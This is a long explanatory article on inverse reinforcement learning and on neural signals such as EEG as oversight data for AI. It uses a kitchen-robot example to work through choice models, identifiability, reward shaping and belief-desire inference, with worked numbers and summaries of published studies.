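# Recovering human goals from behaviour, EEG and body signals to oversee AI: what inverse reinforcement learning predicts

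## What does it mean to recover a goal from behaviour or from a brain signal?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies a reward and an algorithm learns, largely by trial and error, to earn a lot of it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, posed the problem in 1998, and researchers have since applied it to animals, drivers and people demonstrating tasks to robots. Another line of work starts from recordings of the brain or body, chiefly electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Researchers hope an AI system could learn from such recordings whether a person approves of what it is doing, without stopping to ask.

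### The kitchen robot

A robot arm in a kitchen has to find out whether a woman at the table wants the cup or the bottle on the counter. The usual mathematical description of such a scene is a Markov decision process. A *state* is everything about the scene that matters for what happens next, including the positions of the gripper, cup and bottle, and what the gripper holds. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as moving left or closing the gripper. An action can have more than one outcome, since a wet cup may slip, so a *transition rule* gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A *reward function* represents what somebody wants by assigning a number to each step (state, action, next state). If the woman wants the cup, the step that puts it in her hand might be worth 10 and every other step 0.

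A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so the return of a run is R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a cup that arrives on the fourth step is worth 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3, and one that arrives on the sixth step is worth about 5.9. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy uses only actions with the highest expected return.

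The forward problem is to find a policy for a known reward function. In the inverse problem, the observer has the policy, or some samples of behaviour, and wants to find the reward function. An example is the woman getting up and walking to the counter herself while the robot's camera films her.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and inverse planning

Ng and Russell (2000) first formalised the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal and described the set of all reward functions that would make it so. This set is large, a problem they called "degeneracy". As a heuristic for choosing one function, they proposed preferring the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. They intended the method for teaching machines by demonstration and for finding out what a natural system, such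 as an animal, is optimising.

People are not optimal, so later work usually replaces strict optimality with a noisier *choice model*, the assumed link between reward and behaviour. A common one is Boltzmann rationality. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The probability of a in s is then

exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)), with the sum running over all available actions b.

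The person is more likely to choose better actions, and β sets how much more likely. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1.

Cognitive scientists reached nearly the same mathematics by studying how people read each other's intentions. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that an observer infers a person's goal by inverting a model of rational planning, and they noted that this could equally be called inverse reinforcement learning. The inference uses Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a goal, given the actions and the environment, is proportional to the probability of those actions under that goal, multiplied by the goal's prior probability.

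As the woman walks along the kitchen counter, the cup and the bottle lie in the same direction. Each step is equally likely under either goal, so an observer who began at even odds stays there. At the end she can turn left to the cup or right to the bottle, and a wrong turn would add two steps to her route. She turns left. If each step has a reward of −1, discounting is negligible and β = 1, a person who wants the cup turns left with probability 0.88 and a person who wants the bottle does so with probability 0.12, so the observer's probability that she wants the cup rises from 50 to 88 per cent. If the observer instead assumes β = 0.25, which describes a much more erratic walker, the same footage raises that probability only to 62 per cent.

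Baker and colleagues showed sixteen participants short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. When the animation paused, participants rated how likely each goal was. Where two goals shared a shortest path, their ratings stayed close together until the dot stepped towards one of them. The model that fitted these ratings best allowed the goal to change on the way. If someone stops in the street, turns round and runs back, a simpler model with one fixed goal can explain the detour only as noise, while a richer model could infer a change of mind or an errand along the way. The experiment is good evidence about how observers reason, but not that their conclusions about real people are true, since the dots had no goals beyond the paths the experimenters drew.

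Economists have their own version of IRL, called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that under common assumptions it yields the same type of formula for choice probabilities as modern IRL. The two fields interpret the randomness differently. Economists assume that the person always chooses optimally, and that her behaviour looks random only because she knows things the observer does not. Much of the IRL literature instead attributes the randomness to the person, who makes mistakes or varies her choices. If the woman takes the bottle one morning in ten, the economist's model allows that she had a reason that day, while the Boltzmann model treats it as a mistake. The difference is important for a robot designed to help her, but the frequencies alone do not show which explanation is right.

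### Identification, estimation and misspecification

Three questions about recovering a goal are easy to run together.

*Identification* is about whether unlimited data would determine the goal. Suppose the camera covers only the stretch of counter that leads to both objects. Even a million recordings would not change the odds between them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the general point that if two reward functions produce the same behaviour, the data have the same distribution under both, so no estimator can separate them. A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind determine it uniquely, and *partly identifiable* if they only narrow it to a set.

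Partial identifiability is the normal case because a reward function has more unknown values than a policy can determine without further assumptions. If the kitchen has 50 states and 5 actions, a policy has 200 free numbers, four per state, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to one. A reward function has 250 entries if it ignores the next state and 12,500 if it takes the next state into account.

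How serious this problem is depends on what the observer means by a goal, since people use the word both for the object someone is after and for their whole reward function. If the observer only wants to know whether the woman is going for the cup or the bottle, there are two possible answers, and one turn at the end of the counter may be nearly enough to decide between them. To know how long she would wait for the cup before settling for the bottle, or what risk of a broken glass she would accept, the observer needs the whole reward function.

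*Estimation* concerns how much data the observer needs to recover a goal that can be identified. If the woman turns left with a true probability of 0.9, the standard error of an estimate from ten observations is about 0.09, and a thousand observations reduce it to 0.009. Errors also accumulate over the steps of the analysis. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates the error in the estimated choice probabilities from the error in working back from them to long-run values. More footage reduces both errors, as long as the functions the analyst fits are flexible enough to match the truth.

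*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the assumed choice model and how the person really chooses. Suppose the woman does not know that the bottle is behind the kettle, and she takes the cup every day. An observer who assumes that she sees the whole counter concludes that she prefers cups, and grows more confident with each day of filming. The same thing happens with commuters. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the analyst left out of the state. The output may not reveal the error, because the calculation still returns a well-defined reward function, even though it is not the person's.

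We have no perfect model of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such a model would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. They prove that some mismatches between the assumed model and actual behaviour are harmless, but that even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

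More data of the same kind helps only with estimation. To solve an identification problem, the observer needs a different view, such as a camera that also covers the turn, or a new layout in which the two objects lie apart from the start. If the model is misspecified, she needs to know more about the person.

The purpose of the reward function also matters. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitation, where an inferred reward is good enough if it helps to reproduce the behaviour, from trying to learn what someone really wants. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is closer to imitation. Google Maps fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips, and improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24 per cent. That result is compatible with many explanations of why drivers like those routes, but an AI system that acts for people in situations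 they have never faced needs the right one.

### Why add sensors?

*Oversight data* is information from people that developers use to judge, correct or train an AI system. Most of it today is explicit. For example, the woman might score each delivery, say which of two deliveries she preferred, or push the arm away from the bottle. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training AI systems, turns judgements like these into a training signal. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* that giving such feedback takes effort, which can make it shallow. A signal the person gives off anyway would avoid this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes EEG as attractive because it is continuous, it arrives with little delay, and the relevant responses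 are involuntary, so the robot can keep working.

A more ambitious proposal, made by AI safety researchers in 2021, would use brain-computer interfaces, devices that record neural activity and pass it to a computer. The devices would only need to read from the brain, and current non-invasive ones might be good enough. Where a training method now relies on a yes or a no, a recording might give a richer approval signal by showing how strongly and in what way the person reacted. Neural data might also help with value learning if, added to what people say and do, it narrowed the set of values that an AI system could attribute to them. The main gap, which the proposal acknowledges, is that somebody must first link the signals to actual sentiments. This may be hard given the range of human reactions, and it is an open question whether the result would be better than asking people for a score from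 1 to 10.

A richer approval signal would mostly provide more information per minute of a person's time, which improves estimation. Value learning is meant to rule out goals that behaviour leaves open. That is a claim about identification, and more data cannot establish it unless the signal differs between those goals. Both uses depend on a *bridge assumption*, which links a signal to what a person wants, and a false one does the same kind of damage as a false choice model. The most common bridge assumption in this field concerns the *error-related potential* (ErrP), an EEG response within about a second of seeing or making an error. Researchers train a *decoder*, a classifier that assigns the raw recording a label such as "error seen", and then take the label to mean disapproval.

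### The actor and the watcher

When the woman walks to the counter, she is an *actor*, whose own behaviour shows her goal. When she sits at the table and the arm moves, she is a *watcher*, who reacts to what the robot does. Most IRL theory is about actors, but most EEG work on robots is about watchers, so applying the theory to that work takes some care.

Inferring a person's goal from her actions requires a model of how she chooses among her options, whereas inferring it while she watches a robot, perhaps making no choices herself, requires a model of how she reacts. The observer sees her reactions only to what the robot does, so if the arm never moves towards the bottle, her response to that move stays unknown. Bayes' rule still applies. Suppose she is equally likely to want the cup or the bottle, and the decoder outputs "error seen" after 70 per cent of moves towards the object she does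 not want and 20 per cent of moves towards the one she does. If the arm starts towards the bottle and the decoder outputs "error seen", the probability that she wants the cup rises from 50 to 78 per cent. But if she also startles at any sudden movement, and the 20 per cent figure is really 60, the same output raises the probability to only 54 per cent.

Santaniello and colleagues recorded 25 people using a headband that tracks blood flow in the front of the brain with infrared light, a slower signal than EEG. Participants either watched software perform a task (passive trials) or took the controls themselves (active trials). The tasks were two simple video games and a simulated robot arm that had to put a cube on a marked spot. The researchers used classifiers to tell good performance from poor. On the robot task, these reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances misses against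 false alarms) of 0.72 in passive trials and 0.67 in active ones, where chance is 0.50. Watching took less effort, but participants described watching the two games as "boring", and the researchers suspect that boredom weakened the signal.

Some of the passive robot trials resemble the cup and bottle example, because the arm moved smoothly to the wrong place. But the labels for training the classifiers came from the task, not from the participants' wishes. The researchers labelled the software's behaviour as poor whenever they had switched it to worse actions or a wrong target. Everyone could see where the cube belonged, so no one in the study had a private preference for the classifier to detect.

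## How much of a goal does behaviour reveal if the observer knows how the person chooses?

An observer with unlimited footage of the woman in the kitchen would know her policy exactly. If the observer also knew the rule that turns her reward function into that policy, nobody could learn more from the same footage. No real observer knows this much, but the case is a good place to start because it sets a limit on what anyone can find out.

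### Three models of choice

Most IRL algorithms assume one of three choice models, which Skalse and Abate analyse side by side. All of them build on the expected return Q(s, a) or a variant of it. Write P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. With a star to mark optimal behaviour afterwards, the expected return is

Q*(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, b)],

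where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions b available there.

Under the *optimality model*, the person takes only actions with the highest Q*. If two actions tie, the model does not predict how often she takes each.

Under the *Boltzmann-rational model* already described, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)).

Under the *maximal causal entropy* (MCE) model, the person also has a taste for variety. She maximises the expected value of

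Σ γᵗ [R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + αH(π(sₜ))],

where H is the entropy of her choice probabilities in a state. The entropy is zero if she always does the same thing there and highest if she picks at random, and the weight α sets how much the variety is worth to her. Her best policy again has the Boltzmann form, with 1/α in place of β, but a "soft" value takes the place of Q*:

Q_soft(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γα log Σ exp(Q_soft(s′, b)/α)].

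The maximum over next actions has become the logarithm of a sum, which grows with the number of good options.

The two noisy models can therefore disagree about the same person. Suppose the woman can walk to the table, where there is one cup worth 1 to her, or to a shelf with three mugs worth 0.5 each, and discounting is negligible. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model predicts that she goes to the table 62 per cent of the time. With α = 1, the MCE model predicts that she goes to the shelf 65 per cent of the time, because the three mugs together have a soft value of 0.5 + log 3, or about 1.6. Skalse and Abate give a more everyday example, in which a traveller may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several changes because less can go wrong on the direct train.

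### Why a known amount of noise helps

Take a single choice between the cup and the bottle, with nothing to follow, so that the two noisy models coincide. If the woman takes the cup 88 per cent of the time, dividing one Boltzmann probability by the other gives

0.88 / 0.12 = exp(β[Q*(cup) − Q*(bottle)]).

The natural logarithm of the left side, the log-odds, is about 2. This equals β times the difference in value, so an observer who knows that β = 1 can infer that the cup is worth about 2 more to her than the bottle. A perfect optimiser would take the cup every time, whether it was worth 0.002 more or 200 more.

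If a jug is added as a third option and she takes the cup 70.5 per cent of the time, the bottle 26 per cent and the jug 3.5 per cent, then with β = 1 the cup is worth 1 more to her than the bottle, and the bottle is worth 2 more than the jug. An optimiser with the same tastes would always take the cup, so the observer could not tell whether she prefers the bottle or the jug.

Ng and Russell's original result shows how little an optimiser gives away. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it for a reward that depends only on the state. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

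(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of every state, P_a holds the transition probabilities under action a, P_π holds those under the observed policy, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state if the woman keeps acting as observed. The inequality requires only that her action lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as any alternative would. R = 0 always satisfies it, because every action is equally good for someone who wants nothing.

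Skalse and Abate describe the full set of reward functions that have the same optimal actions as the person's true one, when rewards may also depend on the next state. A reward function R₂ belongs to this set if, for some function ψ that assigns a number to each state, the expected value of R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′) in every state equals ψ(s) for the truly optimal actions and is lower, by any amount, for all others. They call changing the true reward function into such an R₂ an *optimality-preserving transformation*. The observer can therefore recover the best policies but generally not how the others rank, and even recovering the best policies requires seeing every optimal action. A woman who is indifferent between the cup and the bottle could take the cup every day out of habit, and the observer could not tell from the footage that the bottle was just as good.

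The set of reward functions that fit the behaviour is much smaller for the two noisy models. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy, or the same MCE policy, exactly when they differ by *potential shaping*, *S′-redistribution*, or both. Neither changes how the reward function ranks policies in the environment where the observer filmed. An observer who knows the form of the noise in a person's choices can therefore learn how that person ranks every way of behaving in that kitchen, including ways she would hardly ever choose.

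If the observer doesn't know β, behaviour doesn't reveal the scale of the rewards. Taking the cup 88 per cent of the time fits both β = 1 with a Q* difference of 2 and β = 4 with a difference of 0.5. The same holds for whole reward functions, since multiplying every reward by 4 multiplies every Q* by 4, and only the product βQ* enters the formula. Skalse and Abate prove that assuming the wrong β, or the wrong α in the MCE model, affects only the scale of the inferred reward, provided that a single value applies in all states. Mistakes of unknown form can distort the inferred reward far more.

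A robot that serves only the woman can ignore the missing scale, because both versions recommend the same actions, but a robot that also serves her husband needs the scale to compare their preferences. Suppose he takes the bottle 73 per cent of the time, which is log-odds of 1. If both have β = 1, her preference for the cup is twice as strong as his for the bottle. If she chooses more carefully, with β = 4, and he still has β = 1, hers is only half as strong as his. If the robot can bring only one drink for both of them, it should bring the cup in the first case and the bottle in the second, assuming their rewards can be compared at all.

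### Potential shaping

Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Potential shaping replaces R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a route through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and later terms cancel the same way until only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every route from the same starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of routes doesn't change. In the Boltzmann formula, each Q*(s, a) becomes Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), and the factor exp(−βΦ(s)) cancels from the numerator and denominator.

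For example, if the counter has a potential of 5 and every other place has 0, with γ = 0.9, the woman gets an extra reward of 4.5 for arriving at the counter and loses 5 for leaving it. If she leaves on the next step, discounting reduces the loss to 4.5, so the visit adds nothing to her total reward. If she lingers, she loses 0.5 for each step she stays, and the discounted total is still zero. So the footage cannot show whether she goes to the counter only for the cup, or whether she also likes arriving there and dislikes leaving.

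This ambiguity rarely matters in practice. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under every transition rule. Even in a rearranged kitchen, a robot can plan with the shaped reward function and still choose what she would have wanted.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much freedom is left when the reward depends only on the state and the action. They use the MCE model with a known weight α. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, they prove that exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and has v as its value function:

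f(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

The observer knows everything on the right except v, which can be anything. In the kitchen with 50 states, the policy leaves 50 unknowns in such a reward function, which are the values of v. The observer cannot separate how much the woman likes an action for its own sake from how much she likes the state it leads to. Some IRL methods fix v through an unstated assumption. According to Cao and colleagues, one widely used formula for the probability of a route makes v constant, which treats the person as someone who never looks ahead.

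Potential shaping is no longer harmless if the discount factor changes. With the counter's potential raised to 100, arriving adds 90 to the reward and leaving subtracts 100. At γ = 0.9 the two still cancel, because leaving happens one step later and its penalty is discounted to 90. But for a robot that plans with γ = 0.8, a one-step visit is worth 90 − 80 = 10, as much as the cup itself, so the robot will make needless detours to the counter. Bringing the discount factors closer together does not solve the problem, because a potential of 1,000 makes the visit worth 10 even at γ = 0.89.

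Skalse and Abate state this as a theorem, using a distance between reward functions that ignores shaping, redistribution and scale. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1, the maximum, if they rank them in opposite order. For any behaviour produced under one discount factor, some pairs of reward functions that explain it have distances arbitrarily close to 1 under any other discount factor, unless the person's actions have no effect on what happens next.

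That is a worst case over all conceivable reward functions, and few people would find a potential of 1,000 at a kitchen counter plausible. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the candidates can help. If each candidate rewards only a single step in the environment, no two candidates differ by potential shaping, so this particular failure cannot occur. The assumption that the woman wants either the cup or the bottle and cares about nothing else comes close to such a restriction, but it protects the robot only if it is true.

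### Rewards for chance outcomes

Two reward functions differ by S′-redistribution if they have the same expected reward for every state and action:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′).

S′ stands for the next state. The reward for one outcome can rise if the reward for another falls enough to compensate.

Suppose wet cups slip from the woman's hand one time in five. One candidate reward function gives 10 for a cup in the hand and −5 for a broken one, so taking a wet cup has an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. Another gives 8.75 for a cup in the hand and 0 for a broken one, which also comes to 7. As long as the cups are wet, she behaves identically under both functions, usually taking the bottle if it is worth 9.

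Once somebody dries the cups, they no longer slip. The cup is then the better choice under the first reward function, at 10 against 9, but the bottle is still better under the second, at 9 against 8.75. An observer who has only seen the woman choose when the cups were wet cannot tell whether she loves cups and hates breakages, or likes cups a little less and does not mind breaking them.

Skalse and Abate show that the two readings can even be opposites. In their slippery gridworld, an agent that tries to move right lands on the square directly to the right, the one above it or the one below it, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for landing on any of those three squares, while another gives −1 for the middle square and 2 for each of the other two. Both average 1. The three squares on the left have the same rewards with the signs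 reversed, and the squares straight above and below are worth 0. When the floor is slippery, the agent moves right under both reward functions. Without slipping, each move lands on the intended square, so the agent still moves right under the first reward function but moves left under the second.

A small change in the transition rule, even in a single state, can bring the distance between two equally good explanations arbitrarily close to 1. Outcomes that never happen are the extreme case, because the observer can assign them any reward without changing the predicted behaviour. This is a problem for a robot that learns from a person and then acts with its own body. Its gripper drops cups at a different rate from the person's hand, and it can do things the person never does, such as sweeping a row of glasses off the counter.

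### Watching in more than one environment

The obvious remedy is to watch the woman in another environment as well. Amin and Singh use *representational unidentifiability* for the ambiguity that no amount of watching could remove. Adding the same constant to the reward of every state, or multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, changes no optimal policy in any environment. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) therefore describe the same wants in different units. The term also covers the fact that someone who wants nothing could behave like anyone else. The remaining ambiguity, *experimental unidentifiability*, arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one the observer watched.

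In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is rewarding too, and the agent passes through it whenever it lies on a shortest path to x. The agent's route through a second maze shows that y does attract it. In a third maze, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent makes this choice when x is exactly 11 steps away and y is exactly 4, the reward at y must be at least 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, of the reward at x.

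Amin and Singh study how many environments it would take to recover an agent's goal in full. They first consider an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities at will and an agent that always chooses optimally. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent stay in one state of each pair or switch to the other, which reveals the state it prefers. Repeating this with the preferred states identifies the best state, and a similar tournament identifies the worst. For each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that ends in the worst state with probability p and in the best with probability 1 − p. If the agent is indifferent at p = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1.

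The experimenter can find each p by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, and can test all the states at once in the same environment. With 50 states and a precision of 0.01, it takes six environments to find the best state, six to find the worst and seven to find the p values, for a total of 19. Doubling the number of states adds only two environments.

Real environments can't be changed at will, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter with a limited choice of environments. They propose choosing each new environment greedily, so that even the least informative response rules out as many reward functions as possible. To rule out nearly as much as the best possible strategy, this approach needs at most a logarithmic factor more environments. They tested the idea on simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares, in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth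 nothing. When they inferred the rewards from a single maze, the best result across 100 random mazes and ten settings of the inference method still had an error of more than 5 on some square, which is half the value of the most valuable square.

Noise makes the task easier here too. Cao and colleagues prove that, under the MCE model with known weights, two environments are typically enough to determine the reward function up to a constant. Two people in the same environment are also enough if they share a reward function but have different discount factors. Either way, the observer has two policies. Each alone is compatible with any value function, but both must be consistent with the same reward function, which gives one equation for every state and action. In the kitchen, that makes 250 equations for 100 unknowns, the 50 state values in each of the two problems.

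The method fails if the equations repeat one another. Cao and colleagues call a pair of problems *value-distinguishing* if

w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = u(s) − δ Σ T(s′ | s, a) u(s′) for all s and a

can hold only when w or u is constant. Here γ and P are the discount factor and transition probabilities of one problem, and δ and T are those of the other. The kitchen counter shows what the second policy contributes. A reward function with an extra 90 for arriving at the counter and −100 for leaving it fits the behaviour of a woman with γ = 0.9. If a guest with γ = 0.8 had the same reward function, he would make detours to the counter. If he makes none, the observer can rule that function out.

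This is the strongest positive result of its kind, but its conditions are hard to meet in a real kitchen. The two people must want the same things, so filming one person in two settings is safer than filming two people in one. The settings or discount factors must also differ enough. Cao and colleagues warn that if the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, for example, the guest's detours would be hard to distinguish from chance.

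The remaining condition is that the reward depends on the state and the action, not on how the action turns out. If the woman's reward for reaching towards a wet cup depends on whether it slips, her reward function has 12,500 entries, but two policies supply at most 400 numbers. To tell whether she loves cups or does not mind breakages, the observer needs to see her with both wet and dry cups, and needs similar variation for every other chance outcome that might matter to her.

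### Deadlines

A deadline can sometimes replace a second environment. If the woman must leave the house in ten steps, her problem changes slightly at each step while her reward function stays the same. On the last step, only the immediate reward counts if she doesn't care where she ends up, so the observer can read the differences in immediate reward directly from the log-odds of her choices. Her earlier choices also depend on later rewards, and the observer can compare them with her last-step choices to separate immediate from future reward.

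Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when knowing how a person chooses is enough to recover their reward function. They studied the MCE model in environments where the outcome of every action is certain. A reward function is *weakly identifiable* if the observer can recover the total reward of each route from a given start, up to a constant. It is *strongly identifiable* if the observer can recover the reward of each individual state and action, up to a constant.

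Weak identifiability always holds in these environments when there is a single starting state, because a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Strong identifiability also requires enough variety among the routes. If the person can eventually get from any state and action to any other, this means that no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every possible loop. The deadline must also be far enough away.

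To see why loops matter, suppose the woman has to alternate between the table and the counter, so every loop has an even length. Adding 1 to the reward of everything she can do at the table and subtracting 1 from everything she can do at the counter doesn't change her behaviour, because with negligible discounting, the total reward changes by the same amount for every route of the same length from the same start. If she can stand still in even one of the two places, some of these routes contain more steps at the table than others, and the observer can detect the change. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse cares about from its path through a maze should give the mouse the option of staying where it is.

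These results can fail when the outcomes of actions depend on chance. If every action takes the woman to a random place, the best MCE policy is to act at random, whatever she thinks of the places. Kim and colleagues use this case to show that even weak identifiability can fail. Cao and colleagues later extended the positive result to some environments with chance outcomes, provided that the person's actions can sufficiently vary how much time she spends in each state. Kim and colleagues also report an earlier finding by economists that behaviour does not determine the reward of individual states and actions if there is no deadline and chance can take the person from any state to any other.

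### How much footage is enough?

Footage is finite, so even the identifiable part of a reward function can only be estimated with some error. If the woman's log-odds of choosing the cup over the bottle are 2, the standard error is about 0.3 after 100 choices and about 0.03 after 10,000. A more consistent person's log-odds are harder to estimate. Someone who takes the cup 999 times in 1,000 has log-odds of 6.9, but about nine in ten samples of 100 choices will contain no bottle, and from those the observer will learn no more than from a perfect optimiser.

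For whole reward functions, theoretical guarantees have only recently matched those for this simple case. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study how well the recovered policy fits the person. They assume the MCE model with a deadline and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance walked and whether the cup arrives. Under these assumptions, they prove an upper limit on the error that is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. They report that earlier limits shrank only with the square root of that number. A hundred times as many demonstrations therefore makes the new limit a hundred times smaller, compared with ten times smaller for the earlier ones.

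The squared error in the feature weights falls at the same rate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can do better when each action's outcome is certain and the choice model is right. Their guarantee does not require the person to visit every part of the environment. Their method looks for the reward function under which the demonstrations look least suboptimal. When outcomes are certain, this gives the same answer as maximum likelihood, the standard statistical approach, which chooses the reward function that makes the demonstrations most probable. When outcomes depend on chance, maximum likelihood may get stuck in a poor local solution, but their optimisation problem remains convex, so any local solution is the best overall.

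The guarantee covers error in the weights, but it counts each combination of features only to the extent that it affects the fit to the person's behaviour. Suppose one of the features is the potential at the counter, which gives a gain for arriving and a matching loss for leaving. The estimated weight on that feature could be 0 or 100, and the measured error would be the same.

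## What is lost when the person's beliefs are hidden or only part of the behaviour is seen?

The results so far assume that the woman knows where everything in her kitchen is, and that the observer sees everything she does. Both assumptions often fail. If she opens a cupboard and finds it empty, the footage is the same whether she wants the cup and expected it there, wants the bottle and expected that, or wants an empty cupboard to put something in.

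### One path, two explanations

To allow for mistakes, the observer has to infer the goal g and the woman's initial belief b₀ together. Bayes' rule becomes

P(g, b₀ | actions) ∝ P(g, b₀) × Π P(aₜ | g, bₜ).

The product runs over the observed steps, and bₜ is her belief at step t, which is b₀ updated by what she has seen since.

Suppose the cup usually stands in the left cupboard and the bottle in the right, but her husband swapped them last night. The observer knows about the swap but not whether she does. She walks to the left cupboard. As before, going to the wrong place adds two steps, so with β = 1 she heads for the cupboard where she expects to find what she wants with probability 0.88. If the observer starts with even odds on her goal and, independently, on her belief, the four combinations come out like this:

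| She wants | She thinks the cup is | Probability of going left | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | on the left | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| cup | on the right | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| bottle | on the left | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| bottle | on the right | 0.88 | 0.44 |

The probability that she wants the cup is still 50 per cent. The observer can be fairly sure that she either wants the cup and missed the swap, or wants the bottle and knows about the swap, but cannot tell which. More recordings of this first move would not help, because both explanations make it equally likely.

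An observer who assumes she knows about the swap will be 88 per cent confident that she wants the bottle. An observer who is 90 per cent sure she missed the swap will be 80 per cent confident that she wants the cup. Both watched the same footage, so they disagree only because they made different assumptions about her beliefs.

Once she opens the left cupboard and sees the bottle, the observer knows what she believes, so her next move shows more clearly what she wants. If she again makes the better choice with probability 0.88, then seeing her close the door and walk to the right-hand cupboard raises the probability that she wants the cup to 88 per cent and the probability that she had missed the swap to 79 per cent.

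A stronger desire can also offset a weaker belief. A cup worth 5 to her that she is 90 per cent sure of finding has an expected value of 4.5, and so does a cup worth 10 that she is 45 per cent sure of finding. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost certain it was closed but needed a book so badly that he went anyway. If he arrives after hours carrying a book due tomorrow, he probably knows the library is closed and has come to use the returns box.

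### How people separate beliefs from desires

The first inverse planning experiments avoided this problem. In their 2009 model, Baker and colleagues assumed that the moving dot could see the whole maze, so its beliefs always matched the world. Even so, the results depended on which kinds of goal the model allowed. In the experiment already described, the changeable-goal model correlated with participants' average ratings at 0.97, compared with 0.82 for the fixed-goal model. A crude rule based only on the dot's last step reached 0.96.

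In a second experiment, another 16 people saw more of the path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The changeable-goal model reached 0.95 and the fixed-goal model 0.57. In a third experiment, 23 people watched example paths, some with repeated detours through the same spot, and predicted the dot's route from a new starting point. A model with an intermediate goal reached 0.96, compared with 0.54 for the changeable-goal model. An observer therefore has to decide which kinds of goal to consider before inferring one, even when the person's beliefs are not in doubt.

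The 2011 experiment added beliefs. A student leaves his office to find lunch on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks, which may be Korean, Lebanese or Mexican. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. The best explanation is that he wanted Mexican food and hoped to find it in the far spot, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

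Participants watched many such paths and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had first believed about the hidden spot. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum analysed sixteen people's ratings of 54 completed paths. Their joint model correlated at 0.90 with the ratings of desires and 0.76 with those of beliefs. Ignoring beliefs made the model worse at inferring desires too. In a version where the student knows every truck's location, the correlations fell to 0.67 for desires and 0.11 for beliefs.

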